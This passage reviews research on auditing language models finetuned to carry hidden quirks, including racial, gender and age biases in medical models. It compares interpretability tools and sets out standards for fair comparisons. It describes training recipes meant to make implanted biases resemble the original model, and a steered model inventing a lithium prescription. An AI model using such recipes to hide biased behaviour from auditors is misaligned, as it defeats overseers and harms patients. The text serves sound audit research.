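The team also found that such correlations can easily mislead. Among the original models, every agent was more accurate on models with better general ability, including an agent that saw only the ten decisions and no tool output. The model's MMLU score could not have helped that agent. The correlation arose because simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage when a model learns them. When the team controlled for the difficulty of the rules, no significant correlation remained. Comparing each model with its retrained version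 avoids this problem because the rule stays the same.

**Medical biases.** The 163 medical models in which training successfully installed a bias show no general pattern. Among the models with a racial bias, those with higher medical accuracy had more relevant Jacobian lens tokens (+0.49). Among those with a gender bias, models with better conversational ability had fewer (−0.40).

How much the tools helped the auditor also depended on the bias. All three tools (the Jacobian lens, an autoencoder and honesty steering) improved the auditor's grades on the race models, but steering lowered them on the age models. In one audit, a steered answer included a made-up prescription for lithium, and the auditor spent a whole run investigating a false link between bipolar disorder and lithium.

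Asking the model to reason step by step often revealed the bias without any of these tools. The models mentioned the bias in 79% of their biased answers about race, 44% of those about gender and 9% of those about age. The auditor's success without tools was also highest for race, followed by gender and then age.

Wang and colleagues advise against using chat data and recommend DPO over supervised finetuning. They also recommend moving the finetuned weights part of the way back towards the original model's. In one age-biased model, keeping 80% of the weight change left the bias about as frequent as before, while medical accuracy recovered towards the original model's. At 60% or less, the model no longer met the team's threshold for the bias.

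DPO needed an extra term that rewards the preferred answer directly. Without it, the average rate of the age bias fell from 63% to 17%, and many models produced gibberish. Chat data made the reasoning of the medical models easier to distinguish from the original's in all six comparisons, partly because the models copied the data's formatting. This advice is meant to produce models that resemble the original, and it does not guarantee that a quirk will be harder or easier to find.

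The paper's activation-naturalness score is easy to misread because it is one minus the share of relevant Patchscope tokens. A score of 100% means the judge found no relevant tokens. The cake model trained on unmixed documents has 22.5% relevant tokens, so it scores 77.5%.

### The Italian-food model from integrated training

The methods seem to disagree clearly on the Italian-food model trained with integrated DPO. Of the seven Italian-food models, it has the highest logit lens score but one of the two lowest scores with oracles and steering. The lens might detect something that the other methods miss, but these scores are not enough to conclude that it does.

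The high score of 0.024 comes from layer 7, where no Italian-food model exceeds the noise floor. The model ranks second at layer 14, with 0.0027, and sixth of seven at layer 15, with 0.00009. Wang and colleagues also applied Patchscope to this model at the middle layer and found that 0.5% of tokens were relevant, with a margin of error that includes zero.

The score's small standard error shows only that the score is similar across token positions, not that it is accurate. A judge looking for words about Italian food, for example, could accept the same irrelevant food words at every position.

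A score below the noise floor cannot support the claim that the lens succeeded where other methods failed. The evidence better supports the reading that no method has clearly detected this quirk. A real trace could still be present, since vocabulary shared with the cake models may have raised the floor.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of training recipes should use the same base model, quirk, reference model, text, token positions and judge, and the trained models should show the quirk equally often. A comparison of detection methods should use the same trained models and the same kind of scoring, so if one method's output goes to a blinded investigator, the other's should too.

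Researchers should choose the layer in advance, or by using models outside the final test, and publish the scores for every layer. If they report the best layer, the noise floor must account for that selection. With a 5% chance of a false positive at each of three independent layers, the chance of at least one is about 14%. Rankings should leave out scores below the floor or treat them as ties.

Reports of expression rates should describe the prompts and the judge. Wang and colleagues give a rate of about 71% for two of the cake models, whereas Szablewski and colleagues report between 23% and 31% for all seven in their main comparison. Reports should also include tests of general ability and coherence, so that readers can tell whether a quirk is well hidden or the model is damaged.

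Control models can show whether a method responds to the quirk or to finetuning in general. Repeated runs are also needed, especially when an AI agent interprets the results. In five attempts on one Pando model, the same agent with the same tool recovered rules with accuracies from 47% to 87%. Repeating the audit on one model measures only the agent's variation, so researchers also need to retrain the model several times to measure how much scores vary between models trained with the same recipe.
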